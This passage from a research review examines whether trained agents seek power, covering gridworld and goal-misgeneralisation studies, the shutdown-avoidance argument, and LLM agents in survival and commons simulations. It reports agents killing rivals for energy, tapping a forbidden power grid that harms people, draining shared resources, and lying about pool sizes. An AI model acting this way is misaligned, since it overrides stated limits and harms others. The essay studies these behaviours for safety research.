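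An example in the original paper shows how much the difference can matter. At a fork, half of an astronomically large number of actions lead left and half lead right. On the left, half of the actions lead to one end state and half to another. On the right, there are three end states, but two of them can each be reached by only one action. An optimal agent has more POWER on the right (0.75 against 0.67 if rewards are uniform). An agent that learns by trying actions at random will almost certainly never find the two rare actions. That leaves it with one usable end state on the right, worth 0.5 on average, so it has more practical power on the left.

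The same could happen in the maze. Trapping the human takes several coordinated steps and brings a reward only later, so a learning agent might settle on a good enough policy without discovering it. Harris and Suo's maze has no ready-made weapon like the beam in Gathering, so an agent trained there would have to learn to use its own body as a barrier. The correlations therefore show where an incentive exists, which supports the weak claim, but they don't test the middle claim about what ordinary training produces.

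*When Empowerment Disempowers* (2025) did use trained agents. It placed RL assistants in gridworlds with several simulated humans and rewarded each assistant for increasing one human's empowerment, an older measure of control based on how much an agent's actions can influence what it observes some number of steps later. Turner and colleagues had criticised this measure because the number of steps is arbitrary. The assistants could significantly reduce another human's rewards and influence over the environment, even though such assistants often seem safe because they don't need to know what their user wants. Rewarding an assistant for the empowerment of both humans lessened the harm but somewhat reduced the user's reward.

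These assistants learned behaviour that took control away from a bystander. Harris and Suo had shown only that such behaviour is valuable in principle. But the assistants' designers had rewarded them for increasing somebody's power. The experiment is therefore good evidence that increasing one party's control can reduce another's, even in a small world, but weak evidence that agents with ordinary goals would learn to seek control for themselves.

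## What trained agents carry into situations they were not trained on

The Gathering and commons game experiments mostly studied agents in the kind of environment they had trained in. The middle claim also covers situations absent from training, so it depends on what an agent carries over when its environment changes.

### A guard at a doorway

An agent in the commons game might hold a walled region by tagging every rival that comes through the only entrance. It could have learned any of several things that would look the same during training.

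It may have a fixed habit of turning and firing whenever the entrance is in view. It may have a skill, such as hitting a moving target, which works against new rivals but does not settle what the agent will use it for. Or it may have a goal, such as eating as many apples as possible, and enough grasp of its surroundings to find new ways of reaching it. A researcher could tell these apart by changing the rivals or the weapon after training:

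| What the agent learned | Faster rivals | A gate with a lever instead of the beam | No rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| A habit | Fires as before and misses | Tries to fire and ignores the lever | Keeps guarding |
| A skill | Adjusts its aim and hits | Ignores the lever, since aiming is no help | Has nothing to aim at |
| A goal, with the ability to find new means | Hits, or protects the apples some other way | Pulls the lever | Leaves the entrance and harvests |

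Real agents would probably be mixtures. But the middle claim can be true only if agents have at least some of what the bottom row describes, because in that claim the agent takes control by a means it never practised.

The goal need not be the one the designers rewarded. An agent that had learned to value an empty territory for its own sake would also pull the lever, and keep the gate shut after the last rival had gone.

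### The shutdown argument

In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) extend the theorems of Turner and colleagues to goal-directed agents. They assume that training gives an agent a goal, which they represent as a reward function. This function may differ from the one the designers used, because everything the agent does in training is optimal for many reward functions. Krakovna and Kramar call the set of these functions the training-compatible goal set, and they assume that training picks one of them at random, with equal probability.

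Now put the agent in a situation that it never met in training. One action shuts it down for good. Other actions lead to states where it can stay, or to which it can keep returning. None of the states within reach occurred in training, so rearranging their rewards produces another goal that fits the training just as well. The argument then takes three steps:

1. Take any goal under which the agent chooses shutdown. It collects the reward for the shutdown state once, but could collect the reward of a state where it stays many times over. The shutdown state must therefore have the higher reward of the two. Suppose it has 0.9 and a neighbouring state has 0.1. At a discount factor of 0.8, staying in the neighbouring state for ever counts as five visits, worth 0.5, so shutdown wins.
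2. Swap the two rewards. Shutdown is now worth 0.1 and staying next door is worth 4.5, so the agent avoids shutdown.
3. Repeat the swap with each of the *n* states to which the agent can keep returning. Every goal that favours shutdown is matched by *n* different goals that don't, so at least *n*/(*n* + 1) of the goals lead the agent to avoid shutdown.

With three such states, the share is at least three quarters, as it was at the fork with three end states on one side. This requires an agent far-sighted enough that staying in any of these states counts for more than one immediate visit. At a discount factor of 0.5, staying forever in a state five steps away counts for only an eighth of an immediate visit.

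Krakovna and Kramar list their simplifying assumptions and ask for research into how likely they are to hold. One is that no reward is negative. If an agent received a reward of -0.1 for every further step and 0 for shutting down, and could earn no other reward, it would do best to shut down at once. Another is that the agent learns a goal at all, which would not be true of a guard that had only a habit.

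The assumption that the goal is chosen at random is harder to accept, because it makes an agent's goal in new situations unrelated to what it learned in old ones. Neural networks usually respond to new inputs according to how much they resemble familiar ones. Researchers can test the assumption by training agents towards one goal and recording what they pursue elsewhere.

### Coins, keys and chests

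*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) reported the first experiments designed to show trained agents competently pursuing the wrong goal. The best known uses CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The researchers trained PPO agents on 100,000 generated levels for 200 million steps. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level and was the only source of reward, worth 10 points.

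Langosco and colleagues then put the coin in random places. The agent still got past the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but pursues a goal other than the one its training rewarded. In a capability failure, by contrast, the agent gets stuck or acts senselessly.

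A replication by Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) shows that the coin had little influence on the trained agent's behaviour. They tested the agent on 50,000 *CoinRun* levels with randomly placed coins, and it got the coin in 59.13% of them. A simple program that only moved and jumped to the right got it in 55.50%. The researchers thought the agent's small lead could come entirely from avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends.

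The agent's goal also did not quite match its own reward estimates. PPO trains a policy alongside a critic, which estimates how much reward will follow from each situation. In CoinRun, the critic's estimates were highest just in front of the end wall, where the coin usually lay in training. When Langosco and colleagues made the wall passable, the agent went straight through it all 114 times it got there. So the policy had learned to move right rather than to reach the place where the critic's estimates were highest.

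A little variety in training largely prevented goal misgeneralisation, which fell sharply once 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins. Rohin Shah and colleagues found in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) that placing coins anywhere in the last fifth of each training level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere in a new level. Both remedies require someone to know which two goals were indistinguishable in the training levels. Armstrong and colleagues used a proprietary algorithm to produce two candidate goals from new levels without reward information. A person then picked the right goal, and the agent reached the coin in 71.70% of levels.

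Langosco and colleagues' *Keys and Chests* experiment comes closer to instrumental behaviour. An agent moved through a maze, collecting keys and using each one to open a chest. Only opening chests earned reward. Training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful, but test mazes had twice as many keys as chests. In the test, the agent routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although half the keys were now useless and the detour delayed its reward. Occasionally it spent the rest of an episode trying to reach the pictures of keys that showed how many it already had.

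This result fits poorly with LeCun's view that instrumental subgoals drive behaviour much more weakly than built-in objectives do. Picking up keys was never rewarded in itself, yet the agent put it ahead of opening chests, which was rewarded. The result doesn't fit Bostrom's reasoning well either, because an agent that planned how to open the chests would have left the spare keys alone. Instead, the agent kept collecting keys after this had stopped being useful. If other agents needed those keys, its hoarding would look like an attempt to gain dominance, but it would come from a learned preference for keys rather than any calculation about power.

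### What 298 agents preferred

*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) studied learned goals on a much larger scale. Its agents moved through eight-by-eight mazes towards an object with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. Reaching the object earned 1 point, and every other step subtracted 0.1. Brown and Young first trained twelve agents on one goal each for 3 million steps. They then trained a copy of each agent on each of eight second goals for another 3 million steps, which brought the number of agents to 108. Further agents, trained with a worthless second object in the maze, raised the total to 298.

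Brown and Young then gave every agent a choice between two objects. They tested 276 pairs a hundred times each and recorded which object the agent reached first. Some objects had shapes that no agent had seen in training.

Each agent's preferences between such objects were largely consistent, though nothing in training required this. For each agent, Brown and Young gave every object a single score, fitted to three quarters of the pairs. In 89.73% of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often.

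The agents usually followed shape more than colour. One trained on a red cross preferred crosses to red things, for example, but one trained on a red diamond preferred red things to diamonds. Langosco and colleagues had found that an agent trained to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. It is therefore hard to predict which feature of its goal an agent will carry over.

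Goals from the first stage of training also survived the second. A simplified version of Brown and Young's model shows how this can happen. Suppose that an object's value to an agent is the value of its colour plus the value of its shape. Training raises the value of the goal object to 1 and then stops, and colour and shape share each increase equally:

| Training | Value of blue | Value of cross | Value of red |
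|---|---|---|---|
| Blue cross | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Blue cross, then red cross | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Red cross only | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A red cross is already worth 0.5 when the second stage begins, so training adds only another 0.5. Blue keeps its value because nothing in this stage lowers it. The shared feature, cross, gains value, and red gains half as much as it would have without the earlier training. If this agent chose between a blue ring and a red ring, it would choose the blue one, even though its latest training rewarded only red things.

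Brown and Young observed all three effects. Old values persisted, shared ones grew stronger, and agents learned new ones less strongly. In their full model, some features gain value faster than others, and training on one feature can change the value of another. With 57 fitted parameters for all 298 agents, the model predicted the preferred object in 88% of clear cases, or 79% excluding episodes in which the agent reached neither object. A version that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well, so order explains only a small part of the differences between agents.

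These results support Krakovna and Kramar's assumption that agents learn something like a goal, since a short list of scores describes most of the agents' choices. They count against the assumption that training picks the goal at random from all those that fit. Agents trained on crosses tended to go for crosses, and Brown and Young could predict much of the rest. For agents like these, *n*/(*n* + 1) is a poor estimate of the chance that one will avoid shutdown. That chance would depend more on how the options resemble what the agent has learned to approach.

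The persistence of old values could matter for dominance. If agents learned under scarcity to value guarding a territory, later training that neither rewarded nor penalised guarding might leave that value in place. This is an extrapolation, because the mazes contained no rivals and walking was the only way to reach anything, so the agents carried preferences into new situations without having to find new ways to satisfy them. Brown and Young also used a single network design and learning algorithm, one kind of maze, at most two stages of training and one random seed per agent.

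### Familiar maps, unfamiliar partners

New co-players can disrupt a trained agent as much as a new map can. DeepMind's Melting Pot suite tests this by keeping the map and replacing the other players. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) calls the ability it tests social generalisation, which it defines as generalisation to unfamiliar social situations that involve both familiar and unfamiliar individuals.

*Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* describes the first version, for which researchers trained groups of agents for a billion steps in each of 21 games. They then tested the trained agents, without further learning, alongside unfamiliar agents in more than 80 scenarios. The trained agents were the majority in some scenarios, while in others they were in the minority and had to fit in with the unfamiliar agents' conventions.

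Social behaviour transferred unevenly. Agents often scored well with the partners they trained with and poorly with strangers. In two of the coordination games, agents trained to maximise the group's total reward did about as well in training as self-interested agents, but with strangers their scores fell closer to those of an agent acting at random. They had practised only with cooperators, so defectors could exploit them. Across the whole suite, agents trained for the group's reward did worse on average than self-interested agents. In the river-cleaning game Clean Up, however, only the agents trained for the group's reward did significantly better than random.

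Peaceful behaviour in training is therefore no better a guide to an agent's general disposition than aggressive behaviour is. The Gathering agents that left each other alone when apples were plentiful had learned to do so under that abundance and with those particular partners. They might have behaved quite differently with agents they had not trained with.

The main Melting Pot score is the average reward of the tested agents, which makes it a limited measure of dominance. An agent can score badly because it trusts strangers too much or because it gets into fights with them that reduce its reward. Melting Pot also reports what the strangers earned, which was usually more alongside agents trained for the group's reward. The suite could not test the guard with a gate and lever, because policies do not transfer between games, which may differ in what an agent sees and what actions it has.

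More recent results give little sign that the problem is solved. Twenty-three teams entered a Melting Pot contest, and the organisers tested the final entries in 51 held-out scenarios. In *Beyond the high score*, Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025) used a statistical model to infer each entry's cooperative abilities from its scores and a list of what each scenario demanded. The best entries were more likely to score highly in scenarios that demanded no cooperative ability, and some lower-scoring entries cooperated better. The organisers reported that the winner used hard-coded rules for particular games. Tešić and colleagues suspect that at least one leading team had optimised for situations that did not require cooperation, though they also think the list of demands needs improvement.

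### Two uses of weak generalisation

A sceptic about power-seeking can use these results to argue that if an agent fights only on the map and against the rivals it trained with, its fighting is a solution to that particular situation and isn't evidence of a disposition to seek power. The pecking orders that newcomers picked up in Chicken Coop don't answer this objection, because the game never changed. It is a strong objection to presenting Gathering or the commons game as a small model of an AI takeover.

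It is weaker as evidence that capable systems will not seek power. Langosco and colleagues point out that RL agents tend to memorise sequences of actions unless their training is varied enough to teach robust abilities. The CoinRun agents trained on 100,000 levels and could still run and jump wherever the coin was. The Gathering agents had tiny networks and trained in one small world, so on a new map they might fail to collect apples efficiently. If they could not find the apples, we could not tell whether they would have fought for them.

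As agents generalise better, they should dominate others out of habit less often, but they could more often seek control where it helps them reach other goals. In CoinRun, more varied training led agents to pursue the coin, as the designers intended. A guard trained in many different worlds would be more likely to leave the entrance when its rivals were gone, and also more likely to pull an unfamiliar lever when they came back. Language models generalise far more widely than any of these networks, so the failures of gridworld agents are a poor basis for predicting what language models will do.

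An experiment to distinguish these possibilities would train agents on thousands of generated maps, with different weapons and with rivals on only some maps. After checking that the agents could harvest well on new maps, the researchers would add a means of exclusion that no agent had seen. Using it would increase an agent's harvest in some worlds but not in others. If agents used it only where it increased their harvest, that would support the middle claim. If they used it everywhere, they would have acquired a preference for exclusion itself. If competent agents ignored it even after having a chance to discover what it did, that would be evidence against the middle claim.

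## Language-model agents competing for resources in simulations

A language-model agent can play a game it has never trained on. Its developers first train a model to predict text, most of it written by people, and then train it further to follow instructions and behave acceptably. A researcher describes a world to the model in a written prompt, and the model replies with an action. In the simulations below, rewards do not change the model as it plays, so its behavior comes from its earlier training and the prompt.

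Unlike most of the gridworld agents, a language model that seizes a resource in one of these simulations has carried the behaviour into a new situation. The behaviour has several possible sources. The model may be continuing a familiar kind of story, such as castaways fighting over the last of the water. It may be following an instruction in the prompt to survive or make a profit. Or it may have worked out that the resource would help it reach a goal. Only in this last case is the act instrumental. One way to separate these sources is to reword the prompt without changing the payoffs. An agent that is reasoning only about how to reach its goal should then act as before.

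### A survival game with no stated goal

In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (August 2025), Masumori and Ikegami tested eight models released in 2024 or 2025 by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They adapted Sugarscape, a 1996 computer simulation in which simple agents compete for food on a grid. An agent uses 2 units of energy when it moves and 1 when it stays put, and it gains 50 from a food source. It dies if it runs out of energy. Agents can also send messages, share energy, use 150 units to produce an offspring, or kill a nearby agent and take its energy.

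The prompt gives these rules but no goal, though it contains hints of one. At every step it includes the agent's age in "steps survived" and a list of its descendants, and it requests the agent's "thoughts and feelings". It also lists killing as an option, with no energy loss specified for it.

In the harshest test, two agents stood side by side with 20 units each in a world without food. If both stay put, both last about 20 steps. If one kills the other at once, it lasts about 40. Masumori and Ikegami also ran a version with one extra sentence, which told the agent that it was a player in a simulation game. The table gives the percentage of runs with an attack or with sharing:

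| Model | Attack | Share | Attack, "game" added | Share, "game" added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83 | 0 | 17 | 17 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0 | 0 | 0 | 17 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 17 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0 | 83 | 0 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50 | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The paper does not state the number of runs, but its percentages and standard deviations are consistent with six runs per condition. GPT-4o would then have attacked in five of the six. The abstract reports attack rates above 80% "in the strongest models", but only GPT-4o reached that level. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, which are both newer than GPT-4o, killed no other agents.

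GPT-4o attacked in only one run of six after reading the sentence about a game. That sentence does not change the energy at stake, so a calculation of what killing gains would not explain the change in behavior. Masumori and Ikegami infer that the model's aggression may reflect a genuine survival instinct, which a mere game does not arouse. It is just as plausible that the model writes whatever tends to follow the kind of text it is given, and that text about a fight for life tends to continue differently from text about a game. The change is uncertain, because a gap that large between two sets of six runs would arise by chance about 8% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked in half its runs under both wordings, as an agent might if it treated attacking as a means to an end.

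The agents' own explanations don't show whether they calculated the benefit of attacking or imitated characters in survival stories. One attacker told its victim, "Apologies, but I need energy to survive. Initiating attack." An agent might write this in either case.

In another test, the prompt did set a task, fetching a treasure within 20 steps. On a safe path, seven of the eight models always complied. When the route led through poison that the prompt described as deadly, compliance fell from 100% to 33% for GPT-4o, GPT-4.1-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro still complied every time. A single survival drive does not explain these results well. Gemini 2.5 Pro killed for energy in half its runs but always walked into the poison, while Claude 3.5 Haiku usually gave its energy away but usually avoided the poison.

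Reproduction is even harder to explain as a means of survival. With plenty of food and no option to attack or share, GPT-4o-mini agents multiplied over 200 steps without being instructed to. Reproducing uses as much of the parent's energy as three food sources provide, and the rules specify no benefit to the parent. The agents may have reproduced because the prompt listed it as an option, or because living things reproduce in human writing.

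### Agents that stopped and agents that went on exploring

A larger simulation held up to 60 agents and had two areas rich in food. GPT-4.1-mini agents settled in these areas once they had plenty of energy and the population had reached its limit, while GPT-4o agents kept exploring the map.

The contrast is relevant to resource acquisition, one of the aims that Bostrom and Omohundro expected nearly any capable agent to have. GPT-4.1-mini stopped when it had enough. This is weak evidence against their prediction, because the agents had no stated goal and could no longer use extra energy to reproduce. GPT-4o's exploring is not clear evidence for the prediction either, because walking uses twice as much energy as staying put, and Masumori and Ikegami do not report that exploring brought the agents more food or more control over others.

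Some of the persistence may come from the agents' memory. Each agent writes a note to itself at every step and reads its last three notes at the next. In a sample log, all three notes begin with "Continuing" and repeat most of the same sentences. Reading such notes may lead an agent to continue whatever it was doing, whether exploring or sitting still. The same agent wrote about maintaining "colony viability", though the rules never mention a colony. It probably got the idea from human writing about animals, settlers or strategy games.

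Masumori and Ikegami attribute survival behaviour to human text in general. They argue that people's writing about decisions contains rules of thumb that evolution refined, and that a model picks up these rules by learning to predict the writing. If they are right, Pinker and LeCun's evolved-drive argument has a gap, because a machine with no evolutionary history could still acquire something like an evolved drive from human writing. The experiment cannot test this, since all eight models learned from human text. It does suggest that human text alone does not determine the outcome, because GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 come from the same developer, yet one attacked in five of six runs and the other never did.

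### Survival as an instruction

*Survival at Any Cost?* (Mohammadi and Yavari, September 2025) simulates four copies of the same model, each explicitly instructed that its "primary goal is to survive by maintaining your personal power" over 13 rounds. Power here means an energy supply, and each agent uses one unit per round. The agents share a battery, from which each can draw up to 5 units at a time, and they can also tap a city grid for 10 units. According to the prompt, the grid supplies hospitals and homes, using it directly harms people, and doing so is forbidden.

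An agent needs 12.5 units to last the game. In the plentiful condition each starts with 30, so none ever needs more. In the scarce condition each starts with 10 and the battery holds another 10, so all four survive if each draws 2.5. Mohammadi and Yavari ran each of eleven models ten times per condition. The table shows how often the four agents together tapped the grid, out of at most 52 turns, and how many agents survived scarcity:

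| Model | Grid uses, plentiful | Grid uses, scarce | Survival, scarce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 24.7 | 36.0 | 100% |
| o4-mini | 26.6 | 34.2 | 100% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 19.7 | 31.3 | 100% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled, 70B) | 18.0 | 21.0 | 98% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 12.2 | 13.8 | 93% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 7.9 | 8.4 | 93% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 5.1 | 5.4 | 68% |
| Mistral Nemo | 4.8 | 4.5 | 75% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 3.9 | 2.6 | 50% |
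| Gemini 1.5 Flash 8B | 0.0 | 0.9 | 40% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.3 | 0.1 | 45% |

When resources are scarce, an agent may tap the grid because it ranks the stated goal above the prohibition. That explanation doesn't apply when resources are plentiful, because an agent could survive without touching either source. Yet o4-mini still tapped the grid on about half its turns in that condition. The paper's totals imply that each o4-mini agent took in about 74 units on top of its initial 30, giving it about eight times what it needed.

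This is the clearest case in the three studies of agents gathering far more than their task required, with stated harm to people. The agents may still not have been building up resources deliberately. The phrase "maintaining your personal power" can be read as an order to keep the level high. Some agents also misjudged their needs. A Gemini 2.0 Flash agent wrote on turn 5 that its 16 units were "dangerously low", although at most nine turns remained and each used one unit. Wanting a safety margin would explain some surplus, but hardly this much.

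The models at the bottom of the table show that a stated survival goal does not always lead to such behaviour. Claude 3.5 Haiku agents almost never tapped the grid, and more than half died under scarcity. The battery held enough for everyone to survive, and the groups used all of it, but probably unevenly, with about two agents per group drawing more than they needed and the other two running out. The agents that died did not lose a fight, and nothing in the reported figures suggests that the survivors meant to exclude them.

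Agents rarely gave each other energy. The prompt, which Mohammadi and Yavari call neutral, may be part of the reason. It warns, under a heading about a "critical survival rule", that every turn spent talking uses up "precious power", and it recommends acting decisively. Both agents also had to travel to the same table before one could give the other energy.

A change of wording had large effects. In one condition, the prompt added that the agent feels strong guilt after tapping the grid and satisfaction after giving or receiving energy. The payoffs stayed the same:

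| Model and condition | Original prompt | Guilt and satisfaction added |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, plentiful | 24.7 | 2.7 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, scarce | 36.0 | 8.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B, plentiful | 19.7 | 1.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B, scarce | 31.3 | 20.8 |

These models had already read that the grid was forbidden and that it kept people alive, but a description of their own feelings restrained them much more than that warning. Some agents then planned to tap the grid first and transfer energy to others afterwards to relieve their guilt. They were reasoning about means, and they treated the guilt that the prompt had just supplied as one of the things to manage.

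Mohammadi and Yavari also tried telling agents about their guilt only after they had tapped the grid. Under scarcity, this reduced Qwen's uses further, to 6.9, probably because the agents could no longer plan around the guilt. All these conditions kept survival as the primary goal, so they cannot show what the models would have done without that goal.

### A king over the commons

In both of these studies, agents could get what they wanted only by taking it. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, May 2026) instead gave one agent power and measured how that agent used it. Its simulation, SovSim, adapts a laboratory experiment that Cox, Ostrom and Walker ran with people.

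Four copies of a model draw on a common pool worth $120 for up to 12 rounds. Each may take up to $30 per round. Whatever remains doubles, up to $120, but the pool collapses if less than $12 is left. An agent's payoff each round is a third of what it took plus a quarter of what everyone left behind. In the first version, all four agents are equal and choose at the same time. In the second, one agent is a boss who sees the others' choices before making its own but has the same $30 limit. The third replaces the boss with a king, who has no limit. In the fourth, the king also announces the size of the pool beforehand and may lie about it.

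Borah ran each version five times with each model. The average number of rounds before collapse, or 12 if the pool survived, was:

| Model | Equals | Boss | King | King who may lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.0 | 12.0 | 12.0 | 8.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 12.0 | 12.0 | 12.0 | 3.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 12.0 | 12.0 | 11.4 | 11.6 |
| o3 | 12.0 | 8.4 | 7.2 | 8.6 |
| GPT-5 | 12.0 | 12.0 | 3.8 | 2.8 |
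| Llama 3.3 70B | 12.0 | 7.8 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| Grok 4.1 (non-reasoning) | 12.0 | 6.6 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| o4-mini | 8.8 | 4.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 12.0 | 4.4 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 12.0 | 12.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 12.0 | 12.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The kings of the last three models took nearly everything in the first round. This looks like an abuse of power, but it was also a poor plan by the game's own payoffs. The following calculation, which is not in the paper, assumes that the three peasants take $12 each and leave the king $84:

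| The king's plan | Payoff in round 1 | Payoff over 12 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Take everything at once | $28 | $28 |
| Take nothing until the last round, then everything | $21 | $259 |
| Take $24 each round, then everything in the last | $23 | $281 |

A king trying to collect as much as possible would keep the pool from running out. Borah separately gave six of the models questions about choosing between maximal extraction and a sustainable strategy, and each answered more than 90% correctly. GPT-4o-mini was one of the six, so it could usually identify the better strategy when asked, but it did not follow a sustainable strategy as king.

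The prompt may have encouraged short-sightedness. It never tells agents to maximise their payoff, but it gives the formula for "Your Payoff This Month", and a king who considered only that figure should take everything. Yao, Chen and Zhang (April 2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, found that the stated horizon can matter a lot. Gemini Pro agents competed in two economic games, one over shares of a resource and one over how much to produce. Agents told to maximise their gain in the current round settled into the selfish equilibrium. Agents told to maximise their total over several rounds changed their choices slowly and explored little. When the prompt also pointed out that everyone gains by bidding less, the agents cooperated. However, that prompt also recommended a strategy, including when to punish a rival, so the agents were partly following instructions when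 they cooperated.

GPT-4o's behaviour in SovSim looks more like instrumental reasoning. In the runs Borah describes, the GPT-4o king took about $15 a round for eleven rounds and about $75 in the twelfth and last. Its stated reason was that there was no need to consider sustainability in the final month. The king's earlier restraint had protected its future income, and it stopped holding back when there was no future income left to protect. GPT-4o peasants reasoned the same way in the last round, so the change did not depend on being king.

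The king did not cause every collapse. Gemini 3.1 Flash peasants took more than an equal share of the sustainable amount in every round, and the pool survived because their king held back. A peasant that expects the king to empty the pool has reason to take more while it can, just as an agent in the commons game has reason to eat the last apple when a rival is near.

When the agents were equals, the same models nearly always preserved the pool. In the boss version, a small inequality was enough to produce something like a dominance relationship. GPT-5's boss took about $30 in each of the 12 rounds, while its workers took about $9 each. At those rates the boss earns about $26 per round and a worker about $19, and the pool refills. The workers' restraint left room for the boss to take more, and neither side changed its behavior. The four copies of GPT-5 settled into unequal roles without fighting,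 but Borah had assigned those roles through the order of moves.

Words such as "king" and "peasant" have strong associations in human writing, so Borah replaced them with neutral letters in the king game. GPT-4o-mini still destroyed the pool in all five runs, and GPT-4o still preserved it in all five, so those associations do not explain how these two models behaved. But GPT-4o-mini was the most destructive model and GPT-4o was one of the most careful, and a model between them might respond more to a change of label.

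The lying is weaker evidence of a disposition. Across six models, kings announced a false figure in 108 of 115 rounds, usually a low one that would lead peasants to take less. But their prompt included a statement that the figure "does not need to match the true pool value" and a request to explain their strategy. A model that follows hints would lie here whether or not it was disposed to seek more control. On average, the lies did not significantly shorten the pool's life, but they were associated with a larger share for the king.

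Borah also compares the kings' first moves with those of 19 people who had played the king for a single round. These people took $18.16 on average, close to GPT-4o's $17.40 and far below GPT-4o-mini's $72.60. But Borah reports that the human peasants had left only $13.41 on average, less than the human kings took, so at least one of these figures must be wrong or mislabelled.

### How much the models differed

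Models in the same situation did not behave more alike as they became more capable, as they should have if a goal and some competence were enough to produce power-seeking. GPT-4.1 never attacked where the older GPT-4o usually did. GPT-5 kings exhausted pools that GPT-4o kings preserved. In the survival study, the larger Qwen 2.5 model tapped the grid far more often than the smaller one. This could mean that competence makes agents more exploitative, but half of the smaller model's agents died under scarcity, so they may have lacked the ability to plan rather than the willingness to cause harm.

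A model's behaviour in one simulation also doesn't reliably predict its behaviour in another. GPT-4o killed for energy but was among the most restrained models in the role of king. GPT-4o-mini never attacked and tapped the grid at a moderate rate, but took nearly everything as king. Claude 3.5 Haiku and o4-mini were more consistent. Claude 3.5 Haiku shared its energy in one study and left the grid alone in another, while o4-mini took heavily from both the grid and the commons.

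The two 2025 studies tested models that developers have since replaced. SovSim includes newer ones. Among them, Gemini 3.1 Flash was as careful as GPT-4o under an honest king but lost the pool after three rounds when the king could lie. More recently still, GPT-6-Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 used zapping in the harvest game of Guo and colleagues, but there is no rate to compare with GPT-4o's five runs out of six.

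## Language models trained by reinforcement in games and tasks

The models in those simulations did not learn from what happened to them. Developers can also train a language model by rewarding it for what it earns in a game, which is how the much smaller networks in Gathering were trained. Such training is the closest available link between the game agents and current AI systems. A Gathering agent learned only from its reward, while a language model starts with what it learned from human writing about sharing, promises and fairness. A sceptic can argue that this background will stop it from learning to grab resources, and training language models in games tests that objection to the gridworld evidence.

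### How a reward changes a pretrained model

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a common training method. The model plays several games from the same starting conditions, and the algorithm compares the results. Suppose an agent earns 30, 20, 20 and 10 points in four games. Compared with the average of the other three games, the first score is 13.3 points higher and the last is 13.3 points lower. Roughly, the algorithm then makes everything the agent wrote in the first game slightly more likely and everything it wrote in the last slightly less likely.

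The comparison does not identify which words earned the points. If the agent bluffed, looked for its rival's weakness and then made a high bid, the reward strengthens all three behaviours in a network that the model also uses for everything else. A network trained on Gathering received only pictures of one small world, so a change in its weights could affect only how it played that game. A change that makes a language model claim more coins might also affect how it negotiates a contract or divides a computing budget, because the model may use the same learned idea of bargaining in each case.

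The change could also stay confined to the game. Developers often train only a small set of added weights, or penalise the model for drifting from its original behaviour, and the model may apply what it learns only when a prompt is worded like the game. Only experiments can show how far the effects spread, and a skill such as bluffing may spread differently from a preference for having more than others.

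### Ten coins and a small temptation

Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, tested whether a model's cooperative habits survive such training. In their game Trust-and-Split, two agents divide ten coins in each of several rounds. Each agent gets a private hand of rock, paper or scissors. A coin is worth 10 points to the agent with the winning hand and 1 point to the other. Each agent sends one message and then states how many coins it wants. If they ask for more than ten in total, the game divides the coins in proportion to their requests.

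Over many rounds, both agents do well if they reveal their hands and let the winner take everything. The table shows an agent's average points per round, calculated here from the rules on the assumption that each agent wins half the hands:

| | The other asks only when it has the winning hand | The other always asks for everything |
|---|---|---|
| **Ask only with the winning hand** | 50 | 25 |
| **Always ask for everything** | 52.5 | 27.5 |

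The game is a Prisoner's Dilemma because an agent gains 2.5 extra points per round by acting greedily, whatever its partner does, while the partner loses 25.

Piche and colleagues trained models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families against copies of themselves, rewarding each agent only for its own points. The agents came to play greedily in all three games tested. Two of these were a division game without messages and a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma whose actions were renamed A and B to make it harder for the models to recognise. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, every model began by earning more than the greedy payoff, then gradually fell to it.

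Unlike the Gathering agents, these language models could see what had happened earlier, and in Trust-and-Split they could also talk to each other. They still both learned to act greedily. Piche and colleagues attribute this to the training algorithm, which treats the partner as part of a fixed environment and ignores how the partner will learn.

This answers part of the sceptic's objection. Earlier work had found that small networks trained in this way learn to defect in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, and pretrained models also learned to defect. However, the pretrained models were fairly small, and they were rewarded directly for taking the contested coins, as agents in Gathering were for collecting apples.

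### A lie that nobody rewarded

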